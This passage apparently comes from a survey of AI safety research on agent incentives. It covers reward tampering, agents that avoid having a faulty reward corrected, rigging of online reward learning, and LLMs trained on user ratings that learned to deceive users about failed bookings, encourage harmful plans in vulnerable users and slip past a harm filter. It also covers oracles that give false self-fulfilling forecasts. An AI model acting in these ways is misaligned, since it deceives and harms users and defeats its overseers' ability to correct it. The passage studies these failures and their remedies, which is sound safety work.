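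One remedy is current-reward optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007. Let s_t be the state at step t and θ_t the reward function in place at that step. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(s_t; θ_t), so it scores each future state by the reward function that will be in place at that time. A current-reward agent at step k maximises the sum of R(s_t; θ_k), so it scores every future state by the reward function in place at step k. That function is already fixed when the agent acts, so the arrow from later reward functions to the agent's utility disappears.

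However, the next reward function still determines what the agent will do next. If the agent takes this into account, another path remains:

first action → next reward function → second action → later state → reward under the first function.

An agent that currently values rocks more than diamonds can foresee that a correction would make it gather diamonds instead. Its best policy is to avoid both the user and the tiles and keep gathering rocks. It no longer corrupts its reward function, but it now avoids having a faulty one corrected.

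In the second version of the design, the agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions by its current reward function. Its plan then does not depend on the next reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles.

| Design | Treatment of the reward function | What the agent gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
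| Current-reward agent that foresees its own change of goal | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores its own change of goal | Allows the correction | Diamonds |

Like Holtman's factory agent, the third agent plans as if its orders were permanent, and it can be just as wasteful. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then, after the correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

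Everitt and colleagues do not consider the third design better in every setting. If the greater risk is accidental damage to a good reward function, designers may prefer an agent that protects it. They may also make this choice without noticing. Earlier analyses suggest that some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values an action by what the agent actually does next, naturally produce the second kind of agent, while Q-learning, which values an action by the best possible next step, may produce the third.

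Both kinds of current-reward agent can still tamper by falsifying the reward function's input while leaving the function itself alone. In a variant of the grid, the agent can see four tiles and can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The reward function, though unchanged, then counts four diamonds whenever the agent points the camera at the goal area.

Hibbard proposed in 2012 to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has covered its own lens can still infer that the diamonds are not there. But the agent might gain by altering the model that forms its beliefs, or by protecting that model from improvement. Everitt and colleagues prevent both as before, by having the agent plan as though its current model will stay in use. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs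 that the function misinterprets.

### When the diagram lacks an arrow

The argument for the third agent depends on the absence of certain arrows from the diagram. The reward function must not directly affect the state of the world, and the reward for a state must not depend on which function is in place at the time. For the second agent, Everitt and colleagues add that the function must carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. They say these assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling and may not fully hold in many settings.

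To see what happens when one fails, suppose the third agent already has the correct reward function. One diamond is within reach and three more are in a locked store. To deter theft, the lock reads the agent's reward function and opens only if the function penalises diamonds. The designers do not know how the lock works, so their diagram has no arrow from the reward function to the state of the grid. That leaves no path through the reward function, so the criterion correctly implies that an agent in that diagram has no incentive to alter it.

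The real grid contains the path

first action → next reward function → lock → diamonds → reward.

If the agent leaves its reward function alone, it can have at most one diamond in the goal area. Stepping on the diamond tile opens the lock, but also changes the function to give −1 per diamond. The agent plans as though it will keep collecting diamonds after the change, so it expects to have four in the goal area and steps on the tile. From the next step onwards, it acts on the altered function and leaves all four diamonds where they are.

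The proof contains no error, so checking it again would not reveal the lock. Someone has to examine each arrow that the designers left out and ask whether anything in the real system could restore it. Everitt and colleagues give a more plausible example, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

Training can also create a connection that the diagram omits. Everitt and colleagues describe a common design in which one program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The action affects the critic's score directly, so if the critic stays fixed, no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the actor's utility. But training adjusts the critic to predict the actual reward, which depends on the state. The actor therefore behaves as if it were trying to control the state, even though it has no incentive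 to do so under the criterion for a single decision.

### Taking one path out of the objective

Current-reward optimisation is a special case of a more general method, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start with the parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call a part delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A user's political opinions are delicate because it may be unethical to rank them. A market price can be delicate because the law may forbid rewarding an agent for moving it. The reward function is delicate because, once altered, it may no longer penalise the alteration.

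A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part and b is some default action, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U when the agent does a, but Z is as it would have been after b].

If the default is to show calm posts, polarising posts score 40, because the calculation uses the opinions the user would have had after seeing calm ones. Current-reward optimisation similarly holds the reward function at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the delicate part of the world to affect the rest, as the reward function affects the lock. Their objective would use the lock's response to the unaltered function, so the store would stay shut in the calculation and the agent would gain nothing by stepping on the tile.

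In one example of the method, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10. If the objective treats the person as still on the path, the agent calculates no reward for the short way, so it takes the long way.

If the person falls in for some other reason, though, the agent takes the short way. In one version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushes the person in by accident and then uses the gap. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases. But the agent has no reason to stop the person from falling, just as the agent with utility indifference had no reason to repair its switch.

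Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 11 for pushing would work equally well here, but their method is meant for cases in which nobody can write down the right penalty. It instead requires an estimate of how the delicate part would have developed without the agent's influence. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how that part changes on its own, or holding it at its current value. Experiments cannot determine the quantity the objective needs, except for effects within a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

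The estimate must not depend on what the agent does, since that would restore the path. This could easily happen with the recommender. *Agent Incentives* warns that the click model must predict what the original user would click on, before earlier posts influenced them. If the designers train it on people who have already read a series of polarising posts, it will predict a 70% click rate for such posts, and the system will go back to showing them. The paper suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one shown.

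### Incentives and side effects

Removing the incentive to influence something does not stop the agent from influencing it. Suppose a second user, with her original opinions, would click on 60% of polarising posts and 50% of calm ones. The repaired recommender shows her polarising posts, and her opinions harden as a side effect. It has no instrumental control incentive on her opinions, because it would score the same 60 if they had not changed.

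The recommender's diagram contains no path through the user's opinions, but this shows only that the system does not harden them as a means to a higher score. The recommender still fails the stricter test for a no-incentive argument, because banning every policy that hardens her opinions lowers its best score from 60 to 50. Carey introduces the term "impact incentive" for the broader tendency to influence something, whether or not doing so helps the agent score.

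Whether the side effects do harm depends on what the agent is influencing. Farquhar and colleagues call something manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm through it, and stable if action without that motive is unlikely to. They compare this distinction to the one between security and safety in computing. Making users type out a command to delete their files prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, while requiring a secret password guards against both. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable, because it comes apart easily under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. Path-specific objectives suit things that are both manipulable and stable, because they remove the agent's motive to manipulate them.

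Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replace the worst, which normally favours recommenders that make their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for this selection so that recommenders no longer gained from altering their users' preferences. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the natural preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

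None of them stopped the drift in simulated users' preferences. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because exposure alone changed what users liked. Accurate recommenders caused more because they showed each user the same topics more often. The simulation assumes that exposure changes preferences, so real users might respond differently, but the results show that removing the incentive is not enough to prevent drift when preferences are unstable.

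An example can prove that something is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open challenge. Some behaviour can harm anything that is manipulable, so nobody can prove it stable against every behaviour. They conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, or for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Even then, the assumption could fail, because the posts that most interest someone might also be the ones that would radicalise her.

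They add that several earlier methods, including current-reward optimisation, also implicitly depend on stability. In the rocks and diamonds grid, the third agent has no reason to change its reward function or to protect it. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses one of the tiles, the agent will take that route and change its reward function on the way.

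## An agent that learns its goal while acting

So far, designers have written the reward function and corrected it when they got it wrong. Another proposal is for the agent to learn the reward function from people's answers and reactions while it works. Agents often find loopholes that nobody foresaw, and people can close them if they are still giving feedback. But an agent that is already maximising its reward can get more reward by steering the learning process toward a goal that is easy to satisfy.

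Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described this as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. An early post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, lists ways an agent might exploit the conflict, such as asking leading questions, choosing the order in which it processes evidence, or threatening people until they give the answer it wants. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a simpler case, in which a bot earns a reward for admitting forum users who know a password, so it gains by telling users the password.

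### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out when an agent can manipulate what it learns. A history h is the complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a reward function R gives each history a number. A learning process ρ maps each history to probabilities over reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

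V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h).

The agent scores each history by the reward function it would learn from that history. An action can raise the score by improving what happens or by changing which reward function the agent learns.

A learning process is unriggable if no policy changes the expected reward function that the agent will learn. Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. Then

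Σ_h P(h | π) × e(h)

must be the same for every policy, and must remain so from any point the agent might reach.

This condition adapts a rule about beliefs, conservation of expected evidence. A person's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a coin that has already landed decides between two reward functions, and the agent, which hasn't seen it, is 50–50 between them. Looking will make the agent certain of one or the other, with equal probability, so the average stays at 50–50 and looking is legitimate. If the agent can also turn the coin to heads, it can change the average, and the process is riggable.

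A learning process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts fixed in its environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h).

The agent infers from its history which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines the reward function. The agent cannot change that reward function by acting, but it can choose how much to learn about it.

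### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. The child's beliefs about its parents determine which properties the learning process has.

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so it asks the mother. The process is riggable because the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

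Now suppose the parents have agreed on an answer, and each answer is equally likely. Asking either parent is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Both parents would reveal the same fact, so this process is uninfluenceable.

Finally, suppose the parents decide independently, so all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent is still worth 5.5 and leads to each goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the family determines the child's goal, which depends on whom the child asks.

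Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with an imaginary ghost that has already chosen the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child cannot tell the ghost from two parents who decide independently.

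The equivalence fails when the child can learn more. Suppose it finds its mother's diary and concludes that she is 80% likely to say "banker". Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. An environment that might contain such a diary was therefore never unriggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer, the diary would have raised the value of asking either one to 8.2, and the child would still have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

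Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might learn. In the example of the child who knows that its parents disagree, suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whether its reward function favors becoming a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of choice sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it.

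For riggable processes, they prove that one can always reassign the reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. This may not happen under the reward functions a designer actually chose. For example, if banking and medicine both gave a reward of 10, the child would gain nothing by rigging the answer.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable process can still reward manipulation. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns its reward when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing. If it would win half its games when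 trying to win, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

*Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* applies the same reasoning to an agent that learns from people's answers. If two answers are equally likely, the agent could build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires her to give the opposite. Both leave the odds at 50–50. Conservation of expected evidence stops the agent from pushing the average in a chosen direction, but not from rewiring the people who supply the evidence.

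### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write that function itself. If we instead specify the function that someone would have written had we never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because what it writes is no evidence of what the person would have written.

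The experiment used a small grid world where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, so the experimenters treated her answer as correct. The ordinary agent adopted the first answer it heard, or stayed at 50–50 if it asked nobody.

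| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
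| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the harder career.

The counterfactual repair has the same weakness as the path-specific objectives discussed earlier, because someone must specify what would have happened without the agent's influence. It also prevents the agent from influencing only the choice of reward function. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Holtman imagines a process that always selects the same reward function, which counts how often the human teacher smiles. The process is unriggable and uninfluenceable, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman concludes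 that the definitions need further constraints, perhaps from a causal model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

### What language models learn from a thumbs-up

Chatbot companies have a commercial reason to train on users' ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect. To see what such training might teach, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the experimenters trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation:

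- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as using drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking at all.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

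These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, even though the model explored only by random sampling and started out almost entirely well behaved. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In these experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could game. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

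A model can get more thumbs-up by targeting its responses to different users. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and the other 980 only to good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-up and encouraging everyone gets 20, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000. The average rating is then only 2 percentage points higher than with good advice for everyone, so a developer watching that average might not notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original.

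Attempts to suppress the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it produced a second-order effect like the one at the ticket desk. The model stopped lying about the booking and instead nudged users not to make one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

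The objective in these experiments is more like Holtman's smile counter than the child choosing a parent. The training rewarded the thumbs-up itself, not the model's estimate of what users wanted, so the goal never changed and there was nothing to rig. A correct argument that the learning process was unriggable would not have protected any of these users.

The main weakness of the experiments is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. Later work gives more reason for caution about simulated users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little earned higher training rewards than agents trained with a more varied one, but did worse on a separate benchmark, which suggests that they had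 exploited quirks of the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), asking a simulated user to be less polite moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty band.

Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to persuade real people that wrong answers were right.

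More recent evidence suggests that many models can target vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 models to act as a company's customer assistant and promote an option that they would not otherwise recommend. Fourteen did so, and 12 used a customer's distress or financial strain as leverage. In one case, a customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher said that money was extremely tight, and the assistant cited her finances as a reason to take the voucher. Across the nine open-source models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no problem. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. The study shows that most of these models already have the skill that user feedback would reward,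 but not that such feedback would teach this behaviour, because Jiang and colleagues gave the models their goals in a prompt.

### Whether real feedback can meet the conditions

Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Feedback that people finished giving before the agent started can be unriggable, because the agent can't influence it. But that feedback can't correct loopholes the agent finds later, which was the reason for learning during the work. Paid annotators are a partial remedy because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

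Some processes that look like careful learning also fail. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that tries to learn whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If the agent asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process is formally sound, although the answer may be false. If it first works out which guard is truthful and then asks that one, the process is riggable, because an agent that finds death easier to provide can put off the question indefinitely or force the truthful guard to say "death".

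The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah partly defended assistance games such as CIRL, the setting of Carey's robot with the sign error. In the discussion of *Reward functions and updating assumptions*, he argued that an agent playing such a game optimally would not rig its learning relative to its initial beliefs. Armstrong agreed, provided those beliefs are about something the agent cannot influence. An agent that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on whatever its programmer says appears to meet this condition, but it can still gain by influencing the programmer.

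Even without rigging, the agent needs assumptions that connect what people do to what they want. Suppose it knows that people refuse heroin when asked, but want it after being forced to take it. If it assumes that people always know and report their true preferences, it may infer that heroin is good for anyone who has been forced to take it. It might then force heroin on people to make them easier to satisfy. Shah accepted that assistance games do not solve this kind of problem.

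Forbidding all influence on preferences would go too far. Someone who dislikes strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and an agent does her no harm by gently suggesting that she try them. The agent needs to distinguish this from forcing heroin on her, and it can't do so using only her preferences at any one moment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when an AI system can change what people want. Each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

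## A system that is rewarded only for accurate predictions

An agent that acts in the world can gain by influencing whatever determines its reward. Developers could instead build a system that only answers questions about the future, reward it only for accuracy, and let people decide what to do with the answers. Researchers call such a system an oracle. Its task is to describe the world, so it seems to have nothing to gain by changing it, but this depends on how developers score its answers and whether those answers affect what happens.

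### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome. Suppose an oracle reports a probability p that a bank will suffer a run this month, and let y be 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule gives the oracle a loss of (p − y)², so a report of 0.7 costs 0.09 if there is a run and 0.49 if there is none. If the chance of a run is q, the expected loss is

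q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error in the report. The second measures how uncertain the event is and does not contain p. As long as the report has no effect on q, the oracle can lower its expected loss only by shrinking the first term, which is zero exactly when p = q. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if, as here, an honest report does better on average than any other. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use its negative as the loss for training large language models.

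The proof requires q to stay fixed. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes this, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

### A forecast that changes its own odds

The bank's customers may read the forecast and withdraw their money. Suppose that reporting a probability p makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.7p. The report then matches the chance it produces only when p = 0.2 + 0.7p, which gives p = 2/3.

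| Report | Chance of a run | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The oracle does best by announcing that a run is certain. This is false, since the chance is only 90%, but the announcement makes the event so much more predictable that the expected loss falls by more than half. Even declaring a run impossible gives a lower expected loss than the honest report. The algebra behind the quadratic rule is correct, but as with the lock that read the agent's reward function, the designers left out a causal arrow, this time from the report to the event.

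Demski turned the worry about such machines into a story in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). He related it to oracles and to inner optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal.

Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects its own outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat such a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability that results from publishing it. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, the world can respond to forecasts in a way that has exactly one fixed point and still makes some other report score better. They also prove that for a response drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best report is almost never an honest one strictly between 0 and 1. In the bank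 example, if the oracle raises its report from the honest 2/3 to 2/3 + d, the error term grows by 0.09d² while the uncertainty term falls by about 0.23d, so the dishonest report scores better when d is small enough.

The possible gap between the oracle's report and the truth depends on how much the report influences the outcome. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the best report differs from the resulting chance by at most half the slope of the response. If the slope were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the gap would be at most 5 percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random responses, the average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and resulting probabilities.

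A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if designers know a limit on the oracle's influence, they can make the error as small as they like. They also prove that any rule with this guarantee must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. In their construction, with a slope of 0.7 and a permitted error of 0.01, the rule must penalize a mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 3,800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

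Requiring honesty also doesn't determine which future the oracle brings about. In another bank example from the same paper, the honest reports are a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. Their expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so an oracle that could only report honestly would do equally well by reporting 10% or 90%. If it could report anything, its best report under the quadratic rule would again be that a run is certain, which would make a run about 95% likely.

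### Whether training would find the false report

These results describe the best policy, which training may never reach. John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine in Demski's story would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Usual training methods give this view some support, because the predictor learns from recorded outcomes that its new reports cannot change. Suppose developers retrain the bank oracle each month on what followed its last report. A report of 0.5 makes the chance 0.55, so the next report is 0.55. That report makes the chance 0.585, and the reports climb towards 2/3.

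Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, because each step takes the outcome as given. If there are several fixed points, the first forecast determines which one the procedure reaches. In their bank example, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and one above 60% leads to 90%. The bank may therefore fail because of how the developers initialised the predictor, even though no one optimised for a bank run.

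*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could still come to exploit its influence. It might search through possible reports and choose the one with the best expected score. A selection process outside ordinary training, such as economic competition, might favour predictors whose forecasts come true. A predictor trained only on historical data might start to use its influence once it learns that it has some. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

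Economic competition can favor a dishonest oracle even if the oracle does not scheme. Suppose a company tries out two oracles on similar banks, one honest and one that always reports 1. It will measure average losses of about 0.22 for the honest oracle and 0.10 for the other, so it will keep the one that always reports 1.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the oracle is so capable that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. The paper's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when no one sees its answer. After each answer, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and sets the reward with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators give the oracle zero reward and shut it down before reading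 the answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer and S the scoring rule. The expected reward is

Pr(erasure) × E[S(F, o) | erasure].

If o is erased, nobody reads it, so F does not depend on it. The original proof then applies, and the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers does not increase the reward, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

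The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if no one read its forecast, which can differ from what happens once the forecast is published. If the chance of a bank run is 30% when no one reads a forecast, the oracle reports 30%, and publishing that report raises the chance to 41%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and the network forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but stayed high for published ones.

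This is the right kind of answer for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want someone to act on the predictions and stop them from coming true. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so the operators don't have to discard real answers.

The argument depends on an automatic judge that the oracle cannot manipulate and that can settle every question without anyone reading the oracle's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's recommendation. The operators must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

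The proof also covers only one question at a time, and it fails if rewards link one question to the next. Suppose the oracle maximises its total reward over two days, with a 1% chance of an erasure on each. By giving a false answer today, it can get its readers to settle the outcome of tomorrow's event in advance, so that tomorrow's expected loss after an erasure is 0 instead of 0.25. If the false answer is off by 0.4, it raises today's expected loss by 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016, but lowers tomorrow's by 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.25, or about 0.0025. Making erasures rarer does not help, because both amounts shrink almost in proportion. The designers therefore need a system that ignores later rewards, which depends on training as well as on the scoring rule.

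Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same demand of their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that the designers consider safe. Otherwise, a series of harmless answers could add up to a dangerous one. For example, they consider it safe to split a 10-bit answer between two oracles limited to 5 bits each only if the operators can score the first oracle before they ask the second. People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the oracle can still make self-fulfilling forecasts. Its designers have to avoid questions where the answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

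### Predictors that compete

A forecast affects the world through what its readers do, so they could ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. Each forecast would then already account for their reaction. But the oracle can gain by steering their choice of action. Hudson recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds half the time, action B succeeds a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle reports honestly, she takes A, and its expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time but forecasts B honestly, she takes B, and its expected loss is about 0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved that with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker takes the best action.

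Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and pays each the amount by which it beats the average of the others. With two predictors and the quadratic loss, the first one's expected score is

[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term, which made lying profitable at the bank, cancels. Neither predictor gains by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action.

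The method must also stop both predictors from telling the same lie. Suppose the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If both predictors claim that A succeeds 20% of the time, she takes B and both score 0. Either predictor could instead tell the truth about A, in which case she would take A and that predictor would score 0.3² = 0.09. If both claim that B succeeds 90% of the time, either can correct its forecast without changing her choice and score 0.65² ≈ 0.42. Hudson proves more generally that in every equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, she takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it. The predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but may have no strict incentive to be honest about them either. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones like this can achieve the result, so designers should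 not expect it to arise by accident.

Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately let models earn more reward by influencing the decision. Models without a competitor became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training avoided this. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and the version with two differing forecasts did so faster than training that only removed the reward for influence.

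The proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose both predictors know that A succeeds 50% of the time, but only the first knows that B succeeds 35% of the time. Its rival believes and reports 10% for B. If the first claims 51% for B, the decision-maker takes B, and the first scores 0.25² − 0.16², or about 0.04. An honest report would have scored 0. So a predictor can gain by steering the decision-maker towards the action it knows more about than its rival does, even if that action is worse for her. Hudson leaves unequal information to future theoretical work, but considers it less worrying when both predictors are part of the same model. In the experiments, random changes to the network made forecasts differ, but this did not lead to dishonesty.

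The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not each dish, the predictor can still influence what he orders. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a very large set of actions with few comparisons, so adding detail doesn't have to make the method impractical.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates what is true without preferring any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the proposal. The predictor should approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed body of data. The data distinguish facts from reports of what someone said. "The Earth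 orbits the Sun" counts as a fact, while a claim on a website becomes "this website stated the following in 2025". The predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true, so it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them, which might give it their drives.

The argument depends on a requirement that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. Nothing in training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out the company's trial of two oracles, since choosing the version that was more accurate after release would favour one whose answers push the world towards what it predicted. Later outcomes may enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

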